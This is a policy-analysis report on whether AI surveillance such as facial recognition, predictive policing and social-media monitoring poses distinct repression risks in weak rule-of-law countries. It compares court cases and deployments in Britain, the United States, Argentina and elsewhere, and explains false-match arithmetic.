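# AI Surveillance and State Repression: Are the Risks Distinct in Global South Countries with Weaker Rule of Law?

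## The question, the tools and the measures

AI surveillance is the use of software to do monitoring that once required people, such as finding a face in a camera feed or sorting millions of online posts. Police and security services use it in rich and poor countries, under elected and unelected governments. They buy it partly out of fear of terrorism or insurgency. The same software can help officials find targets for state repression, meaning arrest, force or threats against people because of their opinions, associations or group membership. It can also have a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or assembly because they fear being watched.

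In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022), Steven Feldstein, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, searched public sources for four kinds of system: facial recognition, city-wide sensor networks, data-driven policing and automated monitoring of social media. He found them in 97 countries, of which 52 were democracies. He used the classification from V-Dem, a research project that sorts countries into four classes. Liberal democracies hold free elections and restrain the executive by law, while electoral democracies hold free elections with weaker restraints. Electoral autocracies hold unfair elections, and closed autocracies give voters no real choice of party.

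The list of those 97 countries shows little more than where the tools are present. Feldstein worked from public material, so he probably missed more systems in secretive states than in open ones. He also counted a country with a small police trial the same way as one with cameras across whole provinces. Among 67 "swing states", his name for weak democracies and mixed regimes, he found the tools in 44. In many cases he could find little about what the authorities did with the software.

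### What "distinct" could mean

Feldstein calls the risks in weak democracies and mixed regimes "acute", and many people would agree without asking what exactly is worse there. The claim bundles together several others, which need different evidence:

- Abuse is likelier. Given the same cameras, officials in a country with weak courts turn them on protesters, journalists or minorities more often. Testing this takes counts of abuse across many countries, and the counts will be worst where reporting abuse is dangerous.
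- Identification has worse consequences. The same alert leads to a short conversation in one city and to a beating or months in a cell in another.
- Remedy is weaker. Remedy is what a wronged person can obtain, such as release, compensation, deletion of data or an order to stop. A court that cannot make the police obey can offer none of it.
- The causes differ. Foreign suppliers, foreign loans or the lack of any statute on personal data may explain abuse in one country, while in another the police stretch laws that exist. The victim may not notice the difference, but anyone trying to prevent the next case will.
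- The technology adds more to state power. A government with informers in every street may gain little from cameras, and one with few detectives may gain a lot. The comparison is with what the same police could do before.

One of these claims may be true in a country where another is false. For example, if the police buy a camera network and never get it working, they will rarely abuse people through it, but anyone they do abuse may still have no remedy.

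Where judges cannot restrain the police, any police tool, from handcuffs to camera networks, is more likely to be abused, the consequences are harsher, and victims have less chance of a remedy. To show that AI adds a danger of its own, researchers would need cases in which police used the software to find someone they would otherwise have missed, or in which people stopped speaking out because of it. Such cases are hard to establish because police seldom explain how they found a suspect.

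Some critics reject the premise that the danger differs by country, arguing that the features which make abuse possible recur under every regime. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) is organised on that principle. The London campaign group puts police facial recognition in Britain under the same heading as its use in Brazil, and in Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. Its chapter on spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone, covers countries from Egypt and Sudan to Poland and Greece, as well as the American immigration agency. Older history also supports the critics, since officials in the United States, a rich democracy, abused their powers by electronically monitoring civil rights activists and protesters. But as Feldstein recalls, that surveillance led to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, in which the legislature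 restricted those powers. The disagreement is about how much such legal restrictions matter.

Other sceptics doubt that weak states can run these systems. Searching for faces requires clean identity records, reliable networks and staff who can maintain both. Feldstein reports that after Lahore, in Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat for several years. He also describes a smart-city project in Kenya that had barely started after thirteen years of legal and logistical trouble. People he interviewed in the Philippines called their government's Chinese equipment largely "security theater". On this view, the danger in poorer countries is, if anything, smaller for now.

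Most of this evidence concerns crime, and a system that fails to reduce crime can still work against dissidents. Finding one known activist whose photograph the police already hold is much easier than lowering a province's crime rate. Equipment that doesn't work can still intimidate people, and Feldstein's interviewees thought that was the purpose of theirs. Blurred images and badly kept lists also lead police to the wrong people. Weak capacity is therefore a fair reason to doubt that the technology adds much to state power in such places, but it has little bearing on what happens to a person the police do pick up.

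### Facial recognition, step by step

Facial recognition software checks whether two pictures show the same person by comparing numbers computed from each face. It first searches each image for regions that look like faces, then rotates and scales them so that the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network, a program trained on many labelled photographs, converts each face into a template, typically a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that pictures of the same person produce more similar lists than pictures of different people.

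Next comes comparison. A common measure of the similarity of two templates *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The score approaches 1 as the templates become more alike. The operator chooses a match threshold, the score above which the software reports two faces as the same person. A low threshold catches more of the people police want but also produces more false matches, in which the software reports two different people as the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more wanted people. No setting removes both kinds of error, so someone has to decide which matters more. After an alert, an officer should compare the two pictures and judge whether they match, but this check only helps if the officer is willing to overrule the software.

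Police use facial recognition in two ways. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, the set of faces the system is searching for. Retrospective facial recognition takes a face from a stored photograph or recording, perhaps of a demonstration, and searches for it in a database. A retrospective search often returns a ranked list of the closest candidates, and it can do so even if the person in the picture is not in the database.

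The size of the watchlist matters more than one might expect. Let *p* be the chance of a false match in a single comparison and *N* the number of faces on the list. If the comparisons are roughly independent, an innocent passer-by sets off an alert with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ Np, when Np is small.

Even a system that errs only once in ten million comparisons will wrongly flag about one in every 1,000 innocent passers-by if it checks each of them against a list of 10,000 faces. Doubling the list roughly doubles the false alerts. This is one practical reason to care about function creep, the use of a system beyond its approved purpose. Each new category of wanted person adds faces to the list and so increases the number of false alerts.

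### Twenty thousand people and one camera

Suppose a camera at a railway station scans 20,000 people in a day. Ten of them are on the watchlist, and the system correctly flags 8 of those, or 80%. At one false match per 1,000 people, the other 19,990 set off about 20 false alerts. Fewer than a third of the day's 28 alerts are correct, even though the system raises no alert for 99.9% of the people who aren't on the watchlist.

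If the false match rate fell to one per 10,000 people and detection stayed at 80%, the camera would produce about 8 correct alerts and 2 wrong ones. If the improvement came from a stricter threshold on the same software, the camera would probably miss some of those 8 people. The share of correct alerts also depends on how many wanted people pass the camera. If only one of the 20,000 were on the list, even the better system would produce about 2 wrong alerts and at most one correct one.

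An average error rate can also hide differences between groups. Feldstein notes that facial recognition tools can misidentify members of some racial or ethnic groups more often than others. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 people in the station belong to a group with a false-match rate of one in 1,000, and the rate for everyone else is one in 10,000. The system would then produce about 2 false alerts for that group and about 1.8 for the other 18,000 people, so a tenth of the crowd would be subject to slightly more than half of the false alerts.

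The harm from a wrong alert depends on what police do with it. The worse system produces 20 wrong alerts. If officers compare the pictures, discard the poor matches and ask the remaining people for identification, the harm is a handful of short delays, some of them humiliating. If officers arrest first and check identity at the station, 20 people lose their liberty that day. Where police beat suspects, or can hold them for weeks before they see a judge, the same 20 alerts are catastrophic for some of those arrested. The better system, with its 2 wrong alerts, could easily do more damage when used by those police than the worse system does when used by careful ones.

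Accuracy protects only the people whom the software would otherwise mistake for someone else. If the ten people on the watchlist are the organisers of a lawful march, the 8 correct alerts are themselves the abuse, and raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would let the police identify the other two organisers as well. Technical standards for false matches would not help any of the organisers, who need a rule about who may be put on the list and a court able to enforce it.

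### Predictions, phones and posts

Predictive policing uses data to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it, and directs police accordingly. Place-based systems divide a city into small cells, fit a statistical model to the dates and locations of past offences, and rank the cells so that commanders can send patrols to the highest-ranked ones. Because crime records partly depend on where police look, extra patrols find more offences in a cell and raise its score in the next round. Person-based systems score individuals on factors such as arrests, associates and travel. False alarms are a much bigger problem here than in the station camera example, because serious violence is rare. If 100 people in a population of a million are planning an attack, and a model correctly flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, police get 80 right names and about 10,000 wrong ones.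 These predictions are also harder to check, because an officer can compare a photograph with a face, but no document shows what somebody was going to do. Preventive detention, which means holding a person to stop an expected act without a charge for one already committed, also prevents police from checking the prediction by waiting, since they can say the detention worked if nothing happens.

Automated monitoring of phones and posts uses several techniques. Social media tools collect posts in bulk, search them for words or images, map who replies to whom, and rank the results for human readers. Telephone records show who called whom, when, and near which mast, so police who obtain them can follow a person's movements without listening to any calls. Deep packet inspection examines internet traffic as it crosses a network, which lets the operator identify, log or block what people do online.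 Encryption hides the text of a message but often not the fact that a phone contacted a particular service. Police can also copy the contents of a phone they have seized, or infect one with spyware. Much of this is ordinary software. AI matters most for sorting what is collected, because governments have long been able to collect far more than their staff could read. Sorting is likely to be least reliable for slang, irony and languages with little training data, which are common in political talk in the countries this report covers.

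Governments often buy several of these tools together. A safe-city system combines networked cameras, face and number-plate recognition and a police control room, often from one supplier. Within a year or two, such a purchase can give police in a poorer country a capability that police elsewhere built up piece by piece, and the law may not keep pace.

### Weak law and the Global South

The Global South is a loose label for the mostly lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and it includes both democracies and dictatorships. A country has the rule of law when public laws bind its officials and independent courts can enforce those laws against them. Global South countries tend to have weaker rule of law because it tends to be stronger in richer countries, but there are many exceptions. The World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025)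 scores 143 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 1. Uruguay scored 0.72 and the United States 0.68. Chile had the same score as Italy and Poland. Hungary, a member of the European Union, tied with Brazil at 0.50, and Russia scored below Kenya.

Britain and Uganda differ in their courts, wealth, police budgets, colonial history and much else, so comparing the two cannot by itself show which of these explains any difference in outcomes. Cases like Brazil and Argentina, which have middling rule-of-law scores and active courts, are more informative than their location would suggest.

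| Country | Score, 2025 | Rank of 143, 2025 | Change in score from 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 0.78 | 14 | −0.1% |
| United States | 0.68 | 27 | −2.8% |
| Argentina | 0.54 | 65 | −1.0% |
| Brazil | 0.50 | 78 | +1.1% |
| India | 0.49 | 86 | −1.7% |
| Uganda | 0.38 | 127 | −1.0% |
| Kenya | 0.45 | 102 | −0.5% |
| Pakistan | 0.37 | 130 | −2.3% |
| Myanmar | 0.34 | 138 | +0.2% |
| Iran | 0.38 | 128 | −0.8% |
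| China | 0.48 | 92 | +0.8% |

The World Justice Project, an independent research organisation, built these scores from the answers of more than 215,000 ordinary people and over 4,100 responses from lawyers and scholars. The scores therefore largely measure experience and perception, and a gap of 0.01 means very little. Each score combines eight dimensions. Four concern the state's conduct, covering limits on its power, corruption, openness and respect for basic rights. The other four are public safety, regulatory enforcement, civil justice and criminal justice.

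Because of that mixture, the overall score is only a rough guide to the danger of surveillance. China scores 0.48, slightly higher than Kenya at 0.45. Yet Kenya's Supreme Court annulled a presidential election in 2017, and no Chinese court could do anything comparable, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party. A government can score well for low crime and efficient regulators even when nobody can stop its police. Kenya has roughly the opposite profile. The World Justice Project ranked it 137th for absence of corruption and 128th for order and security, but 99th for constraints on government and 87th for criminal justice. Singapore has the same score as Britain, 0.78, and Feldstein names it among the states whose surveillance practices already raise concerns about privacy, fairness or the rule of law.

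The index's narrower measures are more relevant to this question. They include whether courts can check the government in practice, whether officials are punished for misconduct, whether police harm suspects during arrest, and whether the state intercepts private communications without a judge's permission. The United States looks somewhat weaker on these than in the overall index, where it ranks 27th. The World Justice Project ranked it 36th for constraints on government and 42nd for fundamental rights.

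Regime type is a different measure. V-Dem classifies countries first by their elections, and in 2021 it moved India from electoral democracy to electoral autocracy, although India scores almost the same as Brazil on the rule-of-law index. Voters may be able to remove a government even when no court will restrain its police, and courts may keep ruling against a government that has tilted the elections. Either elections or courts could limit surveillance, in different ways and at different speeds.

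Legal limits on government are also weakening in most countries, so any division between countries with strong and weak rule of law is provisional. Libertad Digital's *El 62 % de países del mundo sufre un deterioro* (2026) reported that in the World Justice Project's 2026 index, released on 21 October, judicial limits on government had slipped in 63% of countries and freedom of assembly and association in 67%. Brazil rose to 76th and China stayed at 92nd. According to provisional figures in LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026), Britain fell four places to 18th although its score stayed at 0.78, mostly because scores near the top are close together. The United States' score fell by a further 1.8%, and it now ranks 30th, eight places below Uruguay.

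## Britain and the United States: facial recognition under established courts

Britain and the United States score well above every Global South country in the table, so if courts and regulators restrain police surveillance anywhere, the effect should be visible there. Outsiders can also check more of what the police do, because British police publish figures on their scans and Americans who sue the police can obtain police records.

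### How a British deployment works

Before a deployment, police choose a place and draw up a watchlist, mainly of suspects and people wanted by the courts. They park a van with cameras in a busy street, or fix cameras to lampposts, and put up signs. The software deletes faces that match nobody on the list. When it alerts police to a possible match, an officer checks it and decides whether to stop the person. London's Metropolitan Police, or Met, first tried this kind of facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and has used it in regular operations since 2020.

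Early results were poor. At the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, the system South Wales Police were testing raised 2,470 alerts, and 2,297 of them were wrong.

### The Bridges ruling

South Wales Police were also the defendants in the leading British case, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, had been near their cameras in Cardiff while shopping in December 2017 and at a protest outside an arms fair in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. The High Court rejected his claim in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in August 2020.

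The most important ground concerned the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. British judges apply a proportionality test to that right, under which an intrusion must have a basis in law, have a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. The Court of Appeal held that the force had failed the first requirement, a basis in law, because its rules gave individual officers too much discretion over who went on the watchlist and where the cameras were placed. One category on the list covered anyone about whom police wanted intelligence, which could mean almost anybody.

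The judges also found fault with the written assessment of privacy risks that the force had to make under data protection law. The third successful ground was equality law, which requires public bodies to consider discrimination before they act. The supplier treated its training data as a trade secret, and the force had never found another way to check whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The judges held that the police had a duty to find out whether the software was biased, though they did not find that it was.

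Bridges lost on the broadest argument, that scanning so many innocent people to find a few suspects is disproportionate in itself. The judges thought the effect on him was negligible, and held that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many other people also experience it. Critics can reply that the harm of mass surveillance comes from the combined effect on many people. If a thousand people each become slightly less willing to attend a protest, the protest shrinks, and a test that weighs the effect on one claimant does not measure that change.

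The ruling therefore left police free to scan crowds once they had written better rules. South Wales Police stopped scanning, rewrote their policy and later resumed. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software used by South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police. It reported in 2023 that the software produced more false matches for Black people when the threshold for a match was set low. The Metropolitan Police now set the threshold at 0.6 or higher, where the laboratory found no significant imbalance.

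The High Court rejected a second challenge, this one to the Metropolitan Police's policy in London. One of the claimants was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom officers stopped near London Bridge in 2024 after a false match. They questioned him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints. The force's own account, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, attributes the ruling to the policy's safeguards, which the court found clear and effective. The South Wales force in Bridges had lacked clear rules on watchlists and locations.

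### Scans, alerts and arrests

The courts changed the rules for police face scanning but did not slow its spread. South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that the Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025. From October 2025 the force also tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports the results. The rail police's own London trial, which cost £320,000, had much worse results, according to Liang (2026) in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

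| Operation | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Met, 2025 | over 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 |
| Croydon fixed cameras, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | 1 | 173 |
| London rail police trial | over 500,000 | 1 | 0 |

The Met's figures amount to about one false alert for every 290,000 faces, compared with one error in 10,000 for the better of the two hypothetical station cameras in the previous section. The Met says none of the 12 false alerts led to an arrest. These are the force's own counts, but many wrongful arrests are unlikely to have gone unreported, because the people arrested would have lawyers and reason to complain.

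The concern about race is harder to dismiss. In the year to September 2025, the Met recorded ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. The force said in the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. But if 40% of the people passing the cameras were Black and the software treated everyone alike, eight or more of ten errors would fall on Black people about once in 80 such years. If half were Black, it would happen about once in 18. Black people make up roughly 13% of London's population, though the share is higher in some of the places where the Met sends its vans. The software may not be the cause. If Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, Black passers-by are compared with more people who resemble them, which raises their chance of a false match.

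The benefits are also uncertain. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) cites the Met's report that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% from the previous year. A before-and-after figure for one district is weak evidence, because crime may have fallen for other reasons and there is no comparison with similar districts without cameras. The arrests are stronger evidence of a benefit, and some of the suspects were wanted for rape or kidnap.

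With so few false alerts, most of the remaining risk lies in who is on the list. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the Home Office reports, police used the cameras to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching their conditions. The other 79 were on the list because of their status, and the police wanted to check on them. This use goes beyond finding wanted suspects, though many people will approve of it. The government has since extended the technology to civil matters. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) covers ministry documents on live scanning for immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that errors in immigration records could lead officers to the wrong people. This could happen even when the match is accurate, because the mistake would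 be in the record.

### Cameras before a statute

Parliament has never passed a law specifically on police facial recognition. Forces rely on general police powers, data protection law, human rights law and their own policies, which the Home Office calls a "vast patchwork". On 4 November 2026 the department announced that it would legislate for England and Wales. Police would need reason to think that wanted people might be in an area before scanning there. A new watchdog would monitor forces and could, in extreme cases, seek a court order to stop a force from using the technology. A legal code of practice would follow.

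William Webster, who oversees police biometrics as the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). But he asked how officials would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough money. He had also watched recent deployments and seen that practice differed between police forces. As of 17 November the government had not put the bill before Parliament.

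Police are expanding their use of facial recognition before Parliament has legislated. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans, and Cambridgeshire's force scanned 56,000 faces when it first used the technology, in Peterborough (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) listed plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street, London's main shopping street, from December 2026. In June, campaigners at Big Brother Watch had asked the Met to halt until Parliament legislated, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). By the time the law arrives, police will already depend on the network, which will make outright limits harder to pass.

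### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

American police have mostly used retrospective searches, and the best-known failure began with one. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his house, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. State police had searched a database for a face from the shop's blurred security footage, and the possible matches included an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. Their report carried a warning in capital letters that the result was only an investigative lead and not grounds for an arrest.

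A detective put the licence photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the footage but had never seen the thief in person. The contractor picked Williams. The line-up added almost no evidence, though it looked like a separate check, because the software had already selected someone who resembled the man in the footage. The bad match and the poor detective work that followed led to Williams's arrest.

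Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit paid $300,000 and agreed to new rules. Officers may no longer arrest anyone on a face search alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from a search without other evidence. The police also agreed to review every case since 2017 in which they used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. The agreement is a much stronger remedy than money alone because it covers people who never sued, but it came more than four years after the arrest and binds only one city.

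### Mobile Fortify

In 2025 federal immigration agents began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares it with 200 million images in several government databases, according to a Democracy Now! broadcast. At the error rate used earlier, one false match in ten million comparisons, a single search would return about 20 false matches. The photographs agents take in the street are also often poor, which makes mistakes more likely.

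The agents work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the border agency, which are part of the Department of Homeland Security. According to EPIC (2025), a Washington privacy group citing a departmental document, people cannot refuse a scan, and the department keeps their data for 15 years even if they are American citizens. Department policy forbids officials to use a face match as the sole basis for enforcement, but EPIC and its allies argued in a letter to the department that ICE was treating matches as definitive proof of immigration status. Their example, described in Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups demand DHS shut down ICE's Mobile Fortify app*, was a citizen whom ICE had judged deportable based on a biometric match.

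The evidence that agents use the app on protesters is weaker, though it has grown. In November 2025 EPIC could point only to videos of agents aiming phones at demonstrators, which might show ordinary filming. The American Civil Liberties Union of Wisconsin later said that agents had used the app on peaceful protesters and legal observers in Minneapolis and Chicago. A class action in Maine alleges that agents scanned the faces and number plates of people watching them work. Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters* covers that suit alongside reports that the agency had spent months tracking people who follow or film its officers. Illinois and Chicago have also sued over the app.

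Some of the alleged consequences are mild compared with those in later sections. The legal advice site LawHelpNY mentions reports that people lost access to faster airport security after a scan. Such a penalty would still discourage people from observing the police, and those affected may never learn the reason for it. If the allegations are true, officials in a country with strong courts used a new tool against their critics within about a year, which would count against the claim that abuse is confined to weak legal systems.

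Compensation is also harder to get when the officer is federal than it was for Williams, who could sue a city. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), a case about a border agent, the Supreme Court made it very hard to win damages from individual federal officers for violating the Constitution. People can still ask a judge to order an agency to stop the violation, or bring certain claims against the government itself.

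### Six systems compared

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a study by researchers at Harvard and Oxford, looks for such risks in six systems chosen to cover a range of political regimes. The researchers also wanted credible evidence that each system used AI, a purpose such as surveillance or predictive policing, and enough public material in English.

Their American case is the network of number-plate cameras that a private company, Flock Safety, sells to police, businesses and neighbourhood associations. The British case is the police vans. The Amsterdam case is SlimmeCheck, which scored welfare applications for possible fraud. The Israeli case is Lavender, which the army used to recommend people in Gaza as military targets. The Moscow case is Sfera, a face-payment system on the metro that police also use to find people. The last case is the police data platform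 in Xinjiang, in western China.

Sania and colleagues traced each system through ten stages: the original idea, the public justification, procurement, design, integration with other systems, testing, rollout, oversight, built-in safeguards and current state. They drew on audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and journalism, mostly in July and August 2025. At each stage they looked for features that serve six characteristics of authoritarian rule. They had expected those features to differ sharply between regimes, but concluded that they did not.

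Surveillance systems under elected and unelected governments often share several features. Officials link large databases, including ones that other departments built for civil purposes. The law exempts the police or doesn't cover the system, and users ignore the rules that do exist. Some systems record ethnicity, and some unintentionally treat minorities worse. SlimmeCheck's developers, for example, found that it wrongly flagged more applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Fragmented systems are also hard to control because nobody is clearly responsible for them. Flock, its private customers and the police each control only part of Flock's network.

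The mapping of features to systems in the study's appendix shows more of a pattern than that conclusion suggests. Regrouped by type of government, it looks like this:

| Characteristic | Found under elected governments | Found under autocracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More power to coerce | Flock, British vans, Lavender | Xinjiang, Sfera |
| Weaker accountability | Flock, British vans, Lavender | Sfera |
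| Safeguards for show | Flock, Lavender | none |
| Control of information, including invasive monitoring | none | Xinjiang, Sfera |
| Repression before any act | none | Xinjiang, Sfera |
| Exclusion of particular groups | SlimmeCheck, Lavender | Xinjiang |

Among the six cases, pre-emptive repression appears only in China and Russia. In Moscow, police arrested past protesters shortly before public holidays, before any protest had begun. Sania and colleagues cite a count of 141 residents detained over protests in 2022 after the system identified them. Safeguards that exist only for show appear only under elected governments, perhaps because autocracies disclose too little about their safeguards for anyone to test them. Six cases are too few for either pattern to prove much, but the patterns hardly support the view that regime type is unimportant.

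Lavender is an awkward example of democratic risk because Israel holds competitive elections, but the people whom Lavender marked as targets live in Gaza and cannot vote in them. A country can score well overall on democracy or the rule of law while its officials treat some people as outside the protection of its institutions. Non-citizens who meet an American immigration agent are in a similar but less severe position. The British evidence has a different weakness, because the study's criticism of the officers' wide discretion relies on a University of Essex review from 2019, before the Court of Appeal made discretion the central issue in Bridges.

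The researchers admit most of the other limits. Key technical details are secret, the six systems differ greatly in scale and purpose, and the findings cannot be generalised widely. They compared features and did not measure how much harm each system did. They also did not examine features that might prevent authoritarian outcomes, which would include effective courts and regulators, leaving these for later work. The study can therefore show that risky designs exist in democracies, but not how much a strong legal system reduces the damage. None of the six systems operates in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, where most of the countries in this report lie.

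Privacy International's report of 12 October 2026 reaches a similar conclusion about outcomes. It finds that technology erodes human rights in both democratic and authoritarian states, and in some cases effectively dismantles them, often without redress for the victims. The case studies it selected to illustrate such abuse are good evidence that abuse happens under both kinds of government, but they cannot show whether it is equally common or severe under each.

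### Safeguards that worked and safeguards on paper

The safeguards that changed police conduct were backed by an outsider with power or by a test result that officials could not easily dismiss. The Bridges ruling made South Wales Police stop and rewrite their rules, and the Detroit settlement changed what officers need before an arrest. The UK data regulator, the ICO, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex Police, east of London, paused live scanning after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias. SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems studied by Sania and colleagues that officials formally shut down. Amsterdam had tested it in a pilot and could show that it performed worse than the existing method.

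The data regulator's audits are harder to judge, because it will take another audit to show whether officers changed what they do. The regulator examined five British forces and made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted every one at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reported that the regulator found weaker compliance for retrospective searches than for live scanning. That is worrying because police post no street signs about retrospective searches, and one such search led to Williams's arrest.

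Written instructions had much less effect when nobody enforced them. The Michigan detective did not follow the instruction printed in capital letters on the report. Department of Homeland Security agents have apparently relied on a match alone despite the department's rule against it, if EPIC is right. Police officers who search Flock's records must enter a reason, but many enter one too vague to be useful to an auditor. The Israeli army says analysts verify Lavender's targets, but investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues describe checks of about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

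London's rule that an officer must review every alert is also a written instruction. It has a better record, at least against wrongful arrest, though it did not prevent officers from stopping Thompson. The record is better most likely because the Met has to publish its false alerts and defend them in court.

Elected local officials can provide another check, though an uneven one. On 23 October 2026 Crow's Nest listed two American stories about Flock. In one, the head of Ulster County, New York, had barred county agencies from deploying the company's cameras. In the other, an intelligence-sharing centre in Orange County had told police to monitor people who opposed the cameras.

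## Argentina and Brazil: courts and city facial recognition

Argentina and Brazil rank near the middle of the rule-of-law table, and judges in both countries rule against governments. Judges in Buenos Aires shut down a live facial recognition system that has been off for more than four years, while South Wales Police resumed scanning after the Bridges ruling. São Paulo has meanwhile built the largest such system in Latin America.

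### Buenos Aires and the fugitive list

The city government of Buenos Aires, which runs its own police force, launched its Fugitive Facial Recognition System in April 2019. El Cronista's *El polémico plan del Gobierno que usa cámaras para reconocer delincuentes* reported that Diego Santilli, the deputy mayor, defended the system by promising that police would look only for people with outstanding court orders and arguing that no officer could remember thousands of faces.

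The software compared faces on street cameras with a watchlist. The names came from CONARC, the national list of fugitives, and the photographs from the national civil registry, which issues identity cards. A city resolution limited searches to people on the list and required police to destroy the data once a court order lapsed. The city's data agreement with the registry had a similar clause that required a registry official to witness the destruction, according to Ministerio Público Fiscal (2023), the federal prosecution service.

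The fugitive list was unreliable. A clean-up in 2020 cut it from 46,000 entries to 33,000, and the head of the office that managed it accepted that its errors could lead police to the wrong people, according to the court file summarised in Amnesty International's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026). In 2019, police held a man named Guillermo Ibarrola for almost a week because he had the same name as a fugitive (Brodersen, *Reconocimiento facial*, 2025).

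Ibarrola's arrest apparently began with a bad record, unlike Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit, which began with a bad match. The software may have worked perfectly in Ibarrola's case. If the entry for a wanted man leads to his namesake's photograph in the civil registry, the cameras will correctly recognise the namesake, and an officer who compares the two pictures will confirm the match. A stricter match threshold would not prevent this mistake either.

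### The judge's inspection

In 2020 a digital rights group called ODIA challenged the system through an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. CELS, a human rights organisation, joined the case. The two groups argued that the city had never assessed the system's effect on privacy, that most software of this kind discriminates by race, and that nobody controlled the flow of data. The first ruling, *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), records that ODIA also challenged a "preventive" and a "forensic" system that city legislators had written into the same law.

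The judge, Roberto Andrés Gallardo, had the police monitoring centre inspected. He then obtained the fugitive list from CONARC and the names of everyone whose biometric data the civil registry had sent to the city. Police had made almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people, according to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the unconstitutionality* (2023). The fugitive list had fewer than 50,000 names, and the city has about three million residents. The city had obtained data on politicians, union leaders, judges and journalists, among others, according to El Marplatense's *La Justicia detectó el uso irregular de datos biométricos en CABA*.

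A query to the registry is not the same as a face search. Police may have had ordinary reasons to check some of those identities, but it is very unlikely that they had such reasons for all 7.5 million. An expert examination of the system's computers provided firmer evidence, showing that 15,459 people had been in the face search engine without being on the fugitive list. City law allowed searches only for people on that list or named in a court order, so this was illegal use on a large scale. It is weaker evidence of repression, because neither CELS nor Amnesty identifies who added those people or reports that police used a match to act against a critic.

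Gallardo suspended the system in April 2022. City officials had told the court that it was not running, so the order only prevented a restart. He also granted a suspension to a woman police had detained even though she should not have been on the list, and called the city's conduct "illegitimate and arbitrary", according to La Nación's *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento facial*.

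In July 2022 the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case at the city government's request and upheld a challenge to his suspension order, as La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported. CELS, a party to the case, points out that this happened just as the expert's results had given him what he needed to rule. His replacement, Elena Liberatori, largely agreed with him, ruling in September 2022 that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally. The court of appeals upheld her ruling in April 2023.

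The appeal judges said the city could restart its facial recognition system once it had working oversight bodies, had investigated whether the software affected some groups more than others, and had told the public how the system operated. The second condition closely resembles the duty to check for bias that the Court of Appeal enforced in Bridges.

### Why the case succeeded

Argentina's constitution allows associations to sue on behalf of everyone affected. *Amicus curiae en relación con el expediente 182908-2020-0*, a supporting brief from the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, explains that ODIA was legally registered to bring such collective actions. ODIA therefore did not need a client whom the cameras had harmed. In Britain, Ed Bridges lost his broadest argument because the judges weighed the effect on one man and found it negligible. A collective action makes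 it easier for a judge to consider a system's effect on millions of people.

The evidence mattered at least as much. The civil registry, which belongs to the national government, had its own record of the data it had sent, so the city police could not edit or withhold that record. In 2022 political opponents of the city government ran the national government, which may have made the registry more willing to help. If the police had used their own photograph database, as many forces do, there might have been no second set of records to check.

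Gallardo also had the power to order an inspection and an expert examination. The city's rules were fairly strict on paper, and a judge who read only the rules could have found them adequate. The rules also limited searches to people on the fugitive list, so an expert could count the breaches. Breaches of a rule that searches must be "necessary" would have been much harder to count.

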